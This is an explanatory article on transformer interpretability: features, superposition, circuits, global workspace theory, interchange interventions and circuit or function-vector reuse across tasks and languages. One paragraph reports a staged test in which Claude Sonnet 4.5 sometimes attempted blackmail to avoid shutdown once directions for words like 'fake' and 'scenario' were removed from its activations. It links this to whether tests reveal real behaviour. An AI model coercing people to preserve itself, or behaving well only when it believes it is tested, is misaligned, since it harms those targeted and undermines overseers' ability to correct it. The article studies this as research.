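# Central Workspace or Separate Circuits: How Transformer Language Models Coordinate Their Internal Processing

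## What a transformer shares between contexts, and what the question asks

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Most current ones are transformers, a design from 2017. A single transformer, with one fixed set of learned numbers (its weights), can answer a riddle, write a computer program and play a character in a story. Researchers disagree about how much these activities have in common inside the network. They may draw on the same internal representations, or they may use separate mechanisms within the same weights.

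A model given a short Spanish passage that never contains the word "Spanish" can continue it in Spanish and can also say what language it is in. Both tasks depend on the same fact, but the network might represent that fact once and use it for both, or represent it separately for each. Either arrangement would produce fluent Spanish and a correct answer, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internals. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that replaced a representation of "Spanish" with one of "French" in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model gave the wrong name for the language but kept writing in Spanish, so in this case the two tasks do not rely on quite the same representation.

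### How information moves through a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically thousands long in a large model. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The stream passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds a vector to it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine the next token, which is added to the input, and the process repeats.

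Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query from the current position, and a key and a value from that position and each earlier one. It then combines the values, giving the most weight to positions whose keys best match the query, and adds the result to the current position's stream. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, passes the resulting numbers, called neurons, through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies them by a second matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream. Researchers say that a component "reads" the stream when it multiplies the stream's vector by a weight matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output.

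This description of the network goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It is mathematically equivalent to the more familiar picture of blocks stacked on one another, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) points out, but it makes one fact easier to see, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) puts as a formal proposition. If h₀ is the vector for the token, and Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on are the contributions of all the heads and MLP layers so far, then the stream at that position is

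h = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …

and components have no other way of affecting one another across layers or positions. Nothing drops out of the sum. A later component can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

Information therefore passes from each layer to every later layer at the same position, and through attention to later positions. What a late layer computes can reach an early layer only if the model outputs it as a token and then takes that token as input.

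### Features, superposition and circuits

At the first layer the stream holds little more than the identity of the current token, and by the last it holds a prediction of the next one. In between it holds many things at once. Gurnee and colleagues list some that earlier work had found: the part of speech of a word, the length in characters of a line of text, the Golden Gate Bridge, and the fact that the model is being evaluated. Researchers think of each of these as a feature, which is a direction in the space of possible stream vectors. They think of the stream itself as roughly a weighted sum of such directions, h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, where fᵢ is the direction for one concept and aᵢ is how strongly that concept is present.

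A later component can estimate a₁, the strength of "Spanish", by taking the dot product of the stream with f₁. The result would be exactly a₁ if all the feature directions were perpendicular, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, and a model appears to represent far more concepts than its stream has dimensions. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the directions are only close to perpendicular. The dot product then equals a₁ plus a small error from every other active feature, equal to that feature's strength times its overlap with f₁. With ten other features active at the same strength as "Spanish" and overlaps of 0.05, the errors could add up to half the signal at worst, but about a sixth is more typical because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. With a thousand active features, the result would be useless. Superposition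 works because nearly all features are at zero at any moment; for example, the features for operating-system bugs are inactive when the model processes a Spanish recipe.

Single neurons are therefore poor units of study. A neuron takes part in many features, so two contexts can activate the same neurons while representing different things. To find the features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that converts a recorded stream vector into a much longer list of numbers and then rebuilds the vector from that list. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and it penalises activity in the list so that nearly every entry is zero on any given input. Each entry has a corresponding direction, and researchers label the entry by looking at the texts that activate it most. This method doesn't require a list of concepts in advance, but training takes a lot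 of compute and the labels can be wrong. An active feature is also limited evidence about computation, because a model may represent something that it doesn't use for the task.

That requires the circuit, the set of components and connections that together carry out one computation. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, works through an example in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. Given the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model should produce "basketball". At the position of "Jordan", attention brings in the information that the previous token was "Michael". The two names together act as a key, and the MLP layers respond much as a database would, adding what the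 weights have stored about the man. At "of", attention fetches the sport from the earlier position, and the model outputs "basketball".

The circuit does its lookup oddly early, at "Jordan", before the text mentions sport, and it retrieves Chicago along with basketball. The network thus stores facts that later computations may or may not need. If an article about Jordan went on to mention a stadium, the same "basketball" information would help to predict that too.

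### A common channel with private messages

Every component in a transformer reads the same stream, but they may not all use the same information from it. Each component reads through a matrix, which can respond strongly to some directions while reducing others to almost nothing. If an early head writes along a direction to which only one later head responds, only that later head uses the information, even though it is in the stream that every component reads. The network could hold two "Spanish" directions in the same stream at the same position, one affecting the circuits that continue text and the other affecting the circuits that answer questions.

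*Talking Heads* (2024) looked for such lines with a score from Anthropic's 2021 paper, and found some. Let W₁ be the matrix through which an early head writes and W₂ the matrix through which a later head reads. The score is the size of the product W₁W₂ divided by the size of W₁ times the size of W₂. The size of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A score near zero means that almost nothing the early head writes reaches the later head. An early head can influence a later one by changing its queries, values or keys, and the researchers tested one case of each. For queries and values, the signal ran through a subspace of only one or two of the stream's hundreds of dimensions, and the researchers could control the later head by changing the signal there. They found no such channel for keys.

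*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares the residual stream to a wide radio band with room for millions of channels that barely interfere. It aims to map, for a whole transformer, whether components broadcast on shared channels or mostly use one-to-one links. Scores of this kind are computed from the weights alone, so they show which connections are available but not which ones the model uses on a given text.

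A narrow channel can serve more than one task. *Talking Heads* describes a mechanism that suppresses selected items from the context. The paper first analyses it in a single task, then finds that it underlies many behaviours in which a model retrieves something from its context. How many components use a channel and how many contexts use it are therefore different questions, and the second is at issue here.

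### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars in 1988, is a well-developed account in neuroscience of how a system might coordinate its specialised parts. As Dehaene and Naccache describe it in their contribution to the commentary, the brain contains specialised processors, for vision, language and movement among other things, that are fast, work in parallel and are largely closed off from one another. The workspace lets them share results by selecting one piece of information for a time and broadcasting it to all the processors, any of which can then act on it. Because the speech processors also receive it, a person can usually put into words whatever has entered the workspace.

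The workspace has a small capacity, so potential contents compete to enter it. The theory uses this competition to explain some well-known failures of attention, such as when people absorbed in a task do not notice a person in a gorilla costume. Dehaene, Naccache and the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neuronal version of the theory, in which cells with long-range connections amplify and sustain the selected content. These cells are densest in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. Content enters the workspace abruptly. When a stimulus reaches awareness, activity across much of the brain jumps into a sustained state about a quarter of a second after the stimulus, which the theory calls ignition. A weaker stimulus causes only a brief local wave of activity. A stimulus exactly at the threshold causes ignition on some trials and not on others, with few intermediate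 responses.

In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), David Chalmers reported that, in the view of a number of people, standard language models do not seem to have a global workspace. Every component of a transformer reads from the residual stream, but every component also writes to it, so the stream as a whole does not select what is shared. If a transformer has a workspace, it would have to be some smaller part of what the stream carries, and Gurnee and colleagues ask whether a privileged subset of representations plays that role. They do not claim that transformers have the full architecture the theory describes. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and within one pass through the layers it has none of the feedback loops that sustain a content in the brain. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long add, in the same collection of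 commentary, that a language model may have many circuits of very uneven sophistication instead of modules, which would make it unclear what broadcasting "to all modules" means. They also regard the modular picture of the human brain as contested and probably idealised. The theory still provides predictions that researchers can test in transformers without settling whether it is true of people.

In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, controlling action and reporting, from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. Whether a language model coordinates its work through shared representations is a question about access, and it can be answered without settling whether the model has subjective experience.

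### Integrated, fragmented and mixed organisation

If processing is integrated, contexts that need the same information use one shared representation of it. For example, a model would use the same representation of "Spanish" to name the language of a passage, translate the passage, or continue it. If processing is fragmented, each context has its own copy of the information, or its own method that never explicitly represents it.

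The main reason to expect integration is efficiency. With a common format, a circuit can write an intermediate result once and many others can read it. Nanda compares this to well-organised software, where the parts of a program exchange data through agreed interfaces. If many circuits can produce "basketball", many can use it, and the next basketball player needs much the same processing as Jordan, then one consistent direction avoids a lot of duplication. Nanda notes that this argument is limited, because when only one circuit produces a concept and only one reads it, the pair gains little from the common direction and may use another.

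Another question is how this agreement would arise. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, and only a small fraction of the relevant circuits are active on any one text, so each update may reinforce a somewhat arbitrary direction. Training doesn't directly reward agreement between distant parts of the network. Nanda guesses that over many updates the pushes toward one natural direction add up while the rest cancel out. That seems plausible for common concepts, but less so for rare ones or for skills that the model learns from separate bodies of text.

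Most real cases probably lie somewhere between the two pictures. A model may have a shared representation but not use it for a well-practised task, as seems to happen with the Spanish passage. Two circuits may read the same representation of "seven" but process it differently. Or one early component may always write two copies of a fact, each read by different circuits. The copies' activity would rise and fall together, so someone who only observed it might mistake them for one representation, but changing one copy would affect only the tasks that read it. The answer can also differ between layers and between concepts. Even representations that many tasks share might only be a privileged set, without the common mechanisms that would make them a single stream, let alone a workspace in the theory's sense.

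This affects how far anyone can trust a test. Evaluators see a model in a limited number of contexts and have to rely on it in others. If the same representations guide its behaviour in both, there is some reason to expect good results to carry over. If the behaviour is fragmented, a model that is scrupulous in conversation may use different circuits when it manages someone's files, and testing it in conversation will reveal little about those circuits.

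Gurnee and colleagues give an example of how context can affect a model's behaviour. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from its activations, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Its good conduct therefore depended partly on a representation that a real case might not activate, though the model still declined in most of the altered runs. The experiment is not evidence that the model has separate circuits for tests and for real work.

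## Tests that tell one shared representation from several separate ones

The easiest way to compare two contexts is to run the model in each and record which features, neurons or heads are active in both. Measuring this activation overlap requires no intervention, so researchers can do it for many pairs of contexts, but the overlap can be high when the representations are separate or low when they are shared.

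Counting the active features that two contexts have in common can mislead in either direction about whether they share a representation. Suppose a model reads a quiz question about Peru and then a scene from a novel set there. The question activates features for quizzes and requests, while the novel activates features for dialogue, weather and the past tense. Most of the active features differ, yet both contexts may use the same "Peru" direction. Conversely, if two copies of a fact are always active together, they overlap completely even if the model uses only the first copy in one context and only the second in the other.

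### Measures of overlap

The Jaccard overlap of two sets is the number of items they share divided by the number of items in at least one of them. Suppose context A activates 40 of a model's 10,000 features, context B also activates 40, and 10 of these are the same. Together they activate 40 + 40 − 10 = 70 features, so the Jaccard overlap is 10/70, or about 0.14. This is well above chance, even though the number is small. If each context activated 40 features at random, they would share 40 × 40 / 10,000 = 0.16 features on average, and the 10 they actually share is about sixty times as many.

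Random choice is too easy a baseline to beat, because some features are active on almost any English text. If eight of ten shared features are of this kind, only two are informative. A better baseline is the overlap of each context with unrelated texts. Jaccard overlap also depends on the sizes of the sets. If context A activates 40 features and context B activates 400, the overlap can't exceed 0.1, even when B's set includes all of A's. Every attention head produces some output on every text, so a researcher comparing heads also has to decide how much output counts as active.

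A representation can also occupy a subspace of several dimensions. Researchers compare two such subspaces by their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂. An angle of zero means that the subspaces share a direction. Researchers again need a random baseline, because even unrelated subspaces can have a first angle well below 90 degrees. In the 768-dimensional stream of GPT-2 small, two random directions are typically about 88 degrees apart, but two random 100-dimensional subspaces have a first principal angle of only about 48 degrees.

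Centered kernel alignment (CKA) ignores directions and compares the geometry of two sets of activations. A researcher might present the same hundred countries in both contexts, record one vector per country, and stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix X for one context and Y for the other. After subtracting the mean of each column, the researcher calculates

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the countries have the same pattern of similarities in both contexts, for example with France near Belgium and far from Japan. It is near 0 if the patterns are unrelated, although with few items and many dimensions even random vectors score high. Rotating all the vectors of one context makes no difference to it. If context B kept an exact copy of A's representation in perpendicular directions, where no circuit for A could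 read it, the CKA would still be 1.

### Swapping a value between runs

None of these measures shows which representation the model uses in a given context. To find out, researchers have to change a representation and see what happens to the answer. They mainly use the interchange intervention, which replaces a representation's value with one from another run of the same model.

The theory behind swapping activations between runs is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops as a foundation for research on the internal mechanisms of networks. The researcher begins with a simple algorithm that might describe the network. To name the language spoken around Machu Picchu, for instance, a model might first work out the country and then look up its language. The researcher runs the model on a different question, such as which currency a visitor to Mount Fuji needs, and records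 the activation that supposedly holds the country. The researcher then reruns the original question, replacing the corresponding activation with the recorded one. If the algorithm is right, the answer should change from "Spanish" to "Japanese". An answer of "yen" would mean the swap carried over the other question's answer instead of the country.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the fraction of such pairs of inputs for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. It is a stricter test than ordinary accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that is correct on all four of its possible inputs. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, each with 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps. Six give the wrong result, so the interchange-intervention accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%.

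A variable rarely has neurons to itself. Distributed alignment search, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), therefore learns a rotation of the activation space in which some of the new coordinates behave like the variable. In the simplest case the variable lies along one direction v of length one. The swap then changes the activation h of the original run to

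h + (v·h′ − v·h)v,

where h′ is the activation from the other run. Everything perpendicular to v stays as it was.

High accuracy shows that the network and the algorithm respond alike to interventions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such agreement does not establish where in the network each variable is. We need to know these locations to tell one shared representation from several separate ones.

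### Two toy models with the same behaviour

Suppose a model is given a passage in Spanish or French and has two tasks, naming the language and continuing the passage. Let s be +1 for a Spanish passage and −1 for a French one. The model's residual stream holds two numbers. Each task reads one of them and gives the Spanish output if that number is positive and the French output if it is negative. A model that stores s once for both tasks and a model that stores a separate copy for each task give the same output on every input, so no behavioural test can tell them apart.

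| | Shared model | Copied model |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | (s, 0) | (s, s) |
| Naming reads | first number | first number |
| Continuing reads | first number | second number |
| Correct answers on both tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping the first number changes the name | 100% | 100% |
| The same swap changes the continuation | 100% | 0% |

Swapping the first number between a Spanish and a French passage changes the name in both models, so a researcher can't distinguish them by studying only naming. The models give different results when the researcher applies the same swap, without refitting it, to the continuing task. Overlap measures can't distinguish the models. The copied model's stream is the same in both contexts, so every measure indicates complete sharing.

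Even when a transfer succeeds, the researcher also has to look for a swap that changes one task and leaves the other alone. Only the copied model has such a swap. The transfer alone can't tell the two models apart because the two numbers in the copied model always agree, so a search that uses only the naming task may find a mixture of both numbers instead of the first number alone. For example, a swap along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 takes the stream from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). This changes the name correctly every time, but it also changes the continuation, so the copied model looks like a shared one. Every direction between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees from the first axis has the same effect.

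A transfer can also fail because the continuing circuit reads s at an earlier layer or at another token position. To rule this out, the researcher needs a swap at the same layer and position that does change the continuation. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved like the copied model, but its continuation may equally rely on a method that never represents the language as a single value.

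### From co-activation to clamping

Co-activation is the weakest evidence that two contexts share a representation, for the reasons above. Decodability is somewhat stronger evidence, and a researcher can test it by training a simple classifier, or probe, to predict a variable from activations in one context and then trying the probe in the other. Success shows that the information is present in the same format in both contexts, but not that the model uses it. For example, one could add a neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. A probe could decode the gender perfectly from this neuron, even though the neuron has no effect on the model's behaviour.

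Ablation tests whether the model needs a representation. If removing a direction found in context A also ruins performance in context B, both contexts depend on something along that direction, though not necessarily on the same information. If performance doesn't drop, the result is hard to interpret, because backup components can take over when others fail. Transplanting a representation from one context to the other is a more specific test, because researchers can predict which new answer should appear if the representation is shared, and not only that the old answer should get worse.

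The evidence for a shared representation is stronger when one edit changes the answers to many tasks, as in the experiment by Gurnee and colleagues with the representation of "France". If replacing Peru with Japan changes the capital to Tokyo, the currency to the yen and the language to Japanese, the edit can't simply be promoting one word. Each circuit has to use the new country to produce a different answer.

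Even then, the edit may reach some tasks indirectly. Suppose a later layer of the copied model updates the second number from the first. Changing the first number then changes both answers, although the continuing task still reads only its own copy. A researcher can detect this by clamping the second number at its value from an undisturbed run while changing the first. If the continuation no longer changes, the effect went through the copy. Otherwise, the continuing task has some other access to the edited value.

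### Swaps that work for the wrong reason

All of this assumes that a successful swap acts through the model's normal mechanism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that it may not. Its simplest example is a network with an input x, three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and an output equal to twice the second unit plus the third. The output is always x, and only the third unit carries the signal to the output, since the first has no connection to it and the second is always zero.

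Suppose a researcher takes a run with x = 1 and swaps in the value from a run with x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third unit. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had swapped the correct unit. This happens because the two runs differ in the disconnected unit, and swapping along this direction turns that difference into activity in the dormant unit.

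The researchers found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, with sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a drink to". The correct next word is the name that occurs only once, and the model finds it partly by tracking which name came first. Distributed alignment search found a direction for this variable in the neurons of one MLP layer. Swapping the layer's activation along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, but swapping the entire activation slightly increased the preference. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix cancels, the direction's effect fell to 13.5%.

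A direction in the residual stream just after that layer did much better. On average, swapping along it turned the preference for the right name into a weaker preference for the wrong one, whether or not the swap included the part of the direction that the relevant later heads do not respond to. The direction was also only about 39 degrees from the one those heads are most sensitive to. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because no earlier component can bypass it.

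Several researchers who had developed distributed alignment search objected to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the same check to the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the signal. Part of that unit's direction also lies where the output weights cancel it. Without that part, the swap moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the correct answer.

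This calculation leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one makes the output 5 again, so the correct unit passes. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, which is better than the correct one. Either way, the check fails to separate them in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the misleading direction take the role of the correct one. The example shows that the problem is possible, but evidence that it occurs has to come from real models.

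The two groups disagree about what counts as an effect in GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything, since they had reached about 85% in a study of another model. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to an answer, and that three with an effect of this size would be enough to change it. The groups agree about the residual stream, where the replication by Wu and colleagues located the variable after the same layer with 70% accuracy.

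*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) generalises the problem to "hidden pathways", meaning any part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but affects behaviour under an intervention. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models to test how easily a search picks them up. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distributed alignment search took whichever direction worked best, and with the more visible kinds of pathway, 81 to 100% of its successful swaps got most of their effect from the planted pathway.

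Measuring how unusual the altered activation looked did not help on this task, because the misleading swaps tended to look more natural than the genuine ones. Clamping the later neurons did help. Liu and Chen held them within the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, and checked how much of the swap's effect disappeared. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard swaps depended on activity outside those ranges. The rate rose to about 30% on a verb-agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B when they forced the search to avoid the most obvious directions. These figures are reassuring about ordinary swaps, but the check can miss a pathway that keeps every neuron within its usual range and is unnatural only in the combination. In control runs, it caught at most 2.6% of the swaps that worked through such pathways.

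A swap can also mislead by joining two directions that the model does use, but for unrelated purposes. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a swap in Pythia-1B that makes the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural, although English has no such rule. The swap connects a direction that distinguishes men from women to another that sets the number of the verb. This is a problem for anyone looking for shared representations, because it makes information from one process appear to control another.

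The same researchers found a more plausible example in Llama 3.1 8B, where swapping the values in two dimensions seemed to change the carry in two-digit addition. When they swapped in values from a sum with no carry, the model answered 81 instead of 91 for 27 plus 64. But ablating those two dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently does not need them to add. A later component might have compensated for the loss, but the result is a good reason to follow a successful swap with an ablation. Their search could stretch and skew two dimensions as well as rotate them, which gave it slightly more freedom than the standard method.

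### Too many explanations

Even with no hidden pathway, several explanations may fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to test the possible explanations exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly on their own, and the average circuit had more than 500 consistent interpretations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to locate the algorithms' variables in the network, all with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy.

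This proves that perfect scores do not guarantee a unique explanation. The number of explanations grew with network size, and a larger image classifier still had thousands of valid circuits in its last few layers, but this does not show how ambiguous a large language model is. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions.

Méloux and colleagues discuss one possible pragmatic reply, that it may not matter which of two explanations a researcher uses if both predict and control the behaviour equally well. This is reasonable for a single task but less so here, because explanations that agree on one task can disagree about another. In the copied model, swapping the first number and swapping along the diagonal are equally accurate for naming, and only the continuing task shows the difference.

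The ambiguity gets worse if the search can use more than rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for it. The main assumptions are that each layer distinguishes all the inputs and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that produces it. Such a map can in effect identify the input and choose whatever activation gives the required answer. In their experiments, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on the two-names task even in randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task.

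The theorem does not cover searches that use only rotations. But these searches are linear, so they could miss a non-linear representation shared by two contexts, and the model would look fragmented. Such representations may be uncommon. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model holding a causal variable in non-linear form.

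The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that it works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible maps on names that had not occurred in training, accuracy was low. A test for shared representations should therefore fit the map in one context, freeze it, and try it in another with new names and topics. A researcher who instead fits a new map in each context will find the variable in both if the maps are flexible enough, whatever the network does.

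## Circuits and features reused across tasks and languages

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for the two-names task above, where "Anna" should follow "Tom gave a drink to". They called the task indirect object identification, and the circuit was one of the first to be traced almost completely in a language model. At the second "Tom", some attention heads detect that the name has occurred before. At the end of the sentence, inhibition heads read this information and write a signal into the stream. The signal changes the queries of later heads, called mover heads, so that they attend less to "Tom". Mover heads raise the score of whatever token they attend to, which is now mostly "Anna".

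### Names and colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the same heads in a task with quite different wording. The prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. In GPT-2 medium, they first found the name circuit again, along with a "negative mover" head that lowers the score of the repeated name. They measured a head's direct effect with path patching, which swaps the head's output while holding fixed the later heads that are not on the path under study.

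The colour circuit begins and ends like the name circuit. Early heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, and mover heads copy a colour into the answer. In between, the colour circuit uses content gatherer heads, which bring the object's name to the end of the prompt and steer the mover heads towards the right colour. The name circuit instead uses inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads away from the wrong name. Of the 32 heads that were important for at least one task, 25 were important for both, an overlap of 78%.

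GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover gave 78.1%.

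A higher score was to be expected, since the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong. The effect on the mover heads is more informative. They attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the name circuit. The connection from inhibition heads to mover heads therefore works for colours too, even though the model uses it poorly there.

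Circuits for tasks that need other operations overlapped much less with the name and colour circuits. A circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year had 18 components, three of which were also in the name circuit and four in the colour circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities shared four of its 16 components with both, and all four were mover heads.

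### Parts that every task needs

The circuits for two tasks can also overlap because they share components that every task needs. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* with six tasks, from addition to school science questions, in five models of two to four billion parameters. For each task, they collected the attention heads and whole MLP layers that mattered in at least half of 1,000 examples, and ablated them. Ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of scoring components and 5.4 with another. With the first method, the circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.23 between the two methods' circuits for the same task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP layers.

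The results for single neurons were the opposite. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered performance by 27 to 29 points more than ablating another task's neurons, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons.

A count of shared components alone is therefore weak evidence that a model solves two tasks in the same way. The evidence is stronger for names and colours, because Merullo and colleagues counted individual heads, found little overlap with unrelated tasks, and correctly predicted the effect of an intervention.

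Even a shared head may work differently in each task. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between the facts the head responds to and the way its output affects later components, either of which could change. The first seems to change even within the name task, where, according to *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), one head in GPT-2 does its job using different incoming signals depending on which name comes first. Reuse may also involve only the last step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse between a symbolic task and a version in ordinary language, but both end in "yes" or "no", so the shared heads may process the answer rather than the evidence.

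### Function vectors

A more direct test is to take something out of one context and put it into another. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, did this with tasks that a model infers from examples. Given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", a model can work out that it should produce an opposite. The researchers averaged each head's output at the end of many such prompts. They then inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers, which contain no rule to infer, and measured how much the right answer recovered. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, they selected the ten heads with the largest average effect over many tasks. The function vector for a task t is the sum of these heads' average outputs on it:

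v(t) = ā₁(t) + ā₂(t) + … + ā₁₀(t).

Adding the vector for opposites to the stream, about a third of the way through the layers, makes the model give the opposite of a bare word. Across six tasks, accuracy without examples rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B, counting only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. The vector also works in ordinary prose. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', it raised the rate at which GPT-J produced the opposite from 0.3% to 67.7%. Adding it in late layers had little effect, so the vector probably triggers a computation in the layers that follow rather than containing the answer itself.

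Researchers disagree about how much a function vector depends on the form of the prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared vectors for seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular if one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice. Adding the multiple-choice vector for opposites to an open-ended prompt about "salty" mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket. Attention heads other than those used for the function vectors represented the relation more consistently across formats. A vector built from these heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points, whichever format it came from. Such vectors generally had weaker effects, however, than a function vector from the same format as the prompt. In every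 model, the two groups shared at most four of their top 20 heads.

Two other studies found more agreement between formats. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), function vectors worked equally well within and across prompt styles, such as natural language and symbols, in all six models. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that two prompting styles share 73% of the heads it links to a given task, while unrelated tasks often use different heads. Multiple choice may be a harder case because it changes the kind of answer the model must give as well as the question's wording.

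Function vectors can also cross languages. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) found in three models that a vector for translating English into one language also improved the ranking of correct words in other languages. However, in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), the vectors worked mainly at key positions, such as the colon before an answer, and the researchers could not get them to replace examples in Gemma 3 models.

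### The same opposite in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers that does the same work using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They then calculated how strongly the active features influence one another and the output. The result is an attribution graph, a hypothesis about the circuit that researchers can test by intervening in the original model.

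In the graphs for the English, French and Chinese prompts, early features detect the language from cues such as the opening quotation mark. Other features represent smallness and the request for an opposite. These activate features for "large" that respond to many languages, and the language features then direct the output to the word in the right language. Of the 27 multilingual features in the graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after the researchers simplified them.

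The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with synonym features from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. Swapping in "hot" features derived from English produced the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the language features changed the language while keeping the rest of the computation. However, the synonym features needed six times their normal activation, which raises the risk that the edit worked through a hidden pathway.

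To test beyond the three prompts, the researchers recorded which features were active on paragraphs and on their translations, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Features in the first and last layers were highly language-specific, while those in the middle layers were shared between languages much more often. English still differed from the other languages, since the shared features for "large" had stronger direct connections to the English word than to its equivalents.

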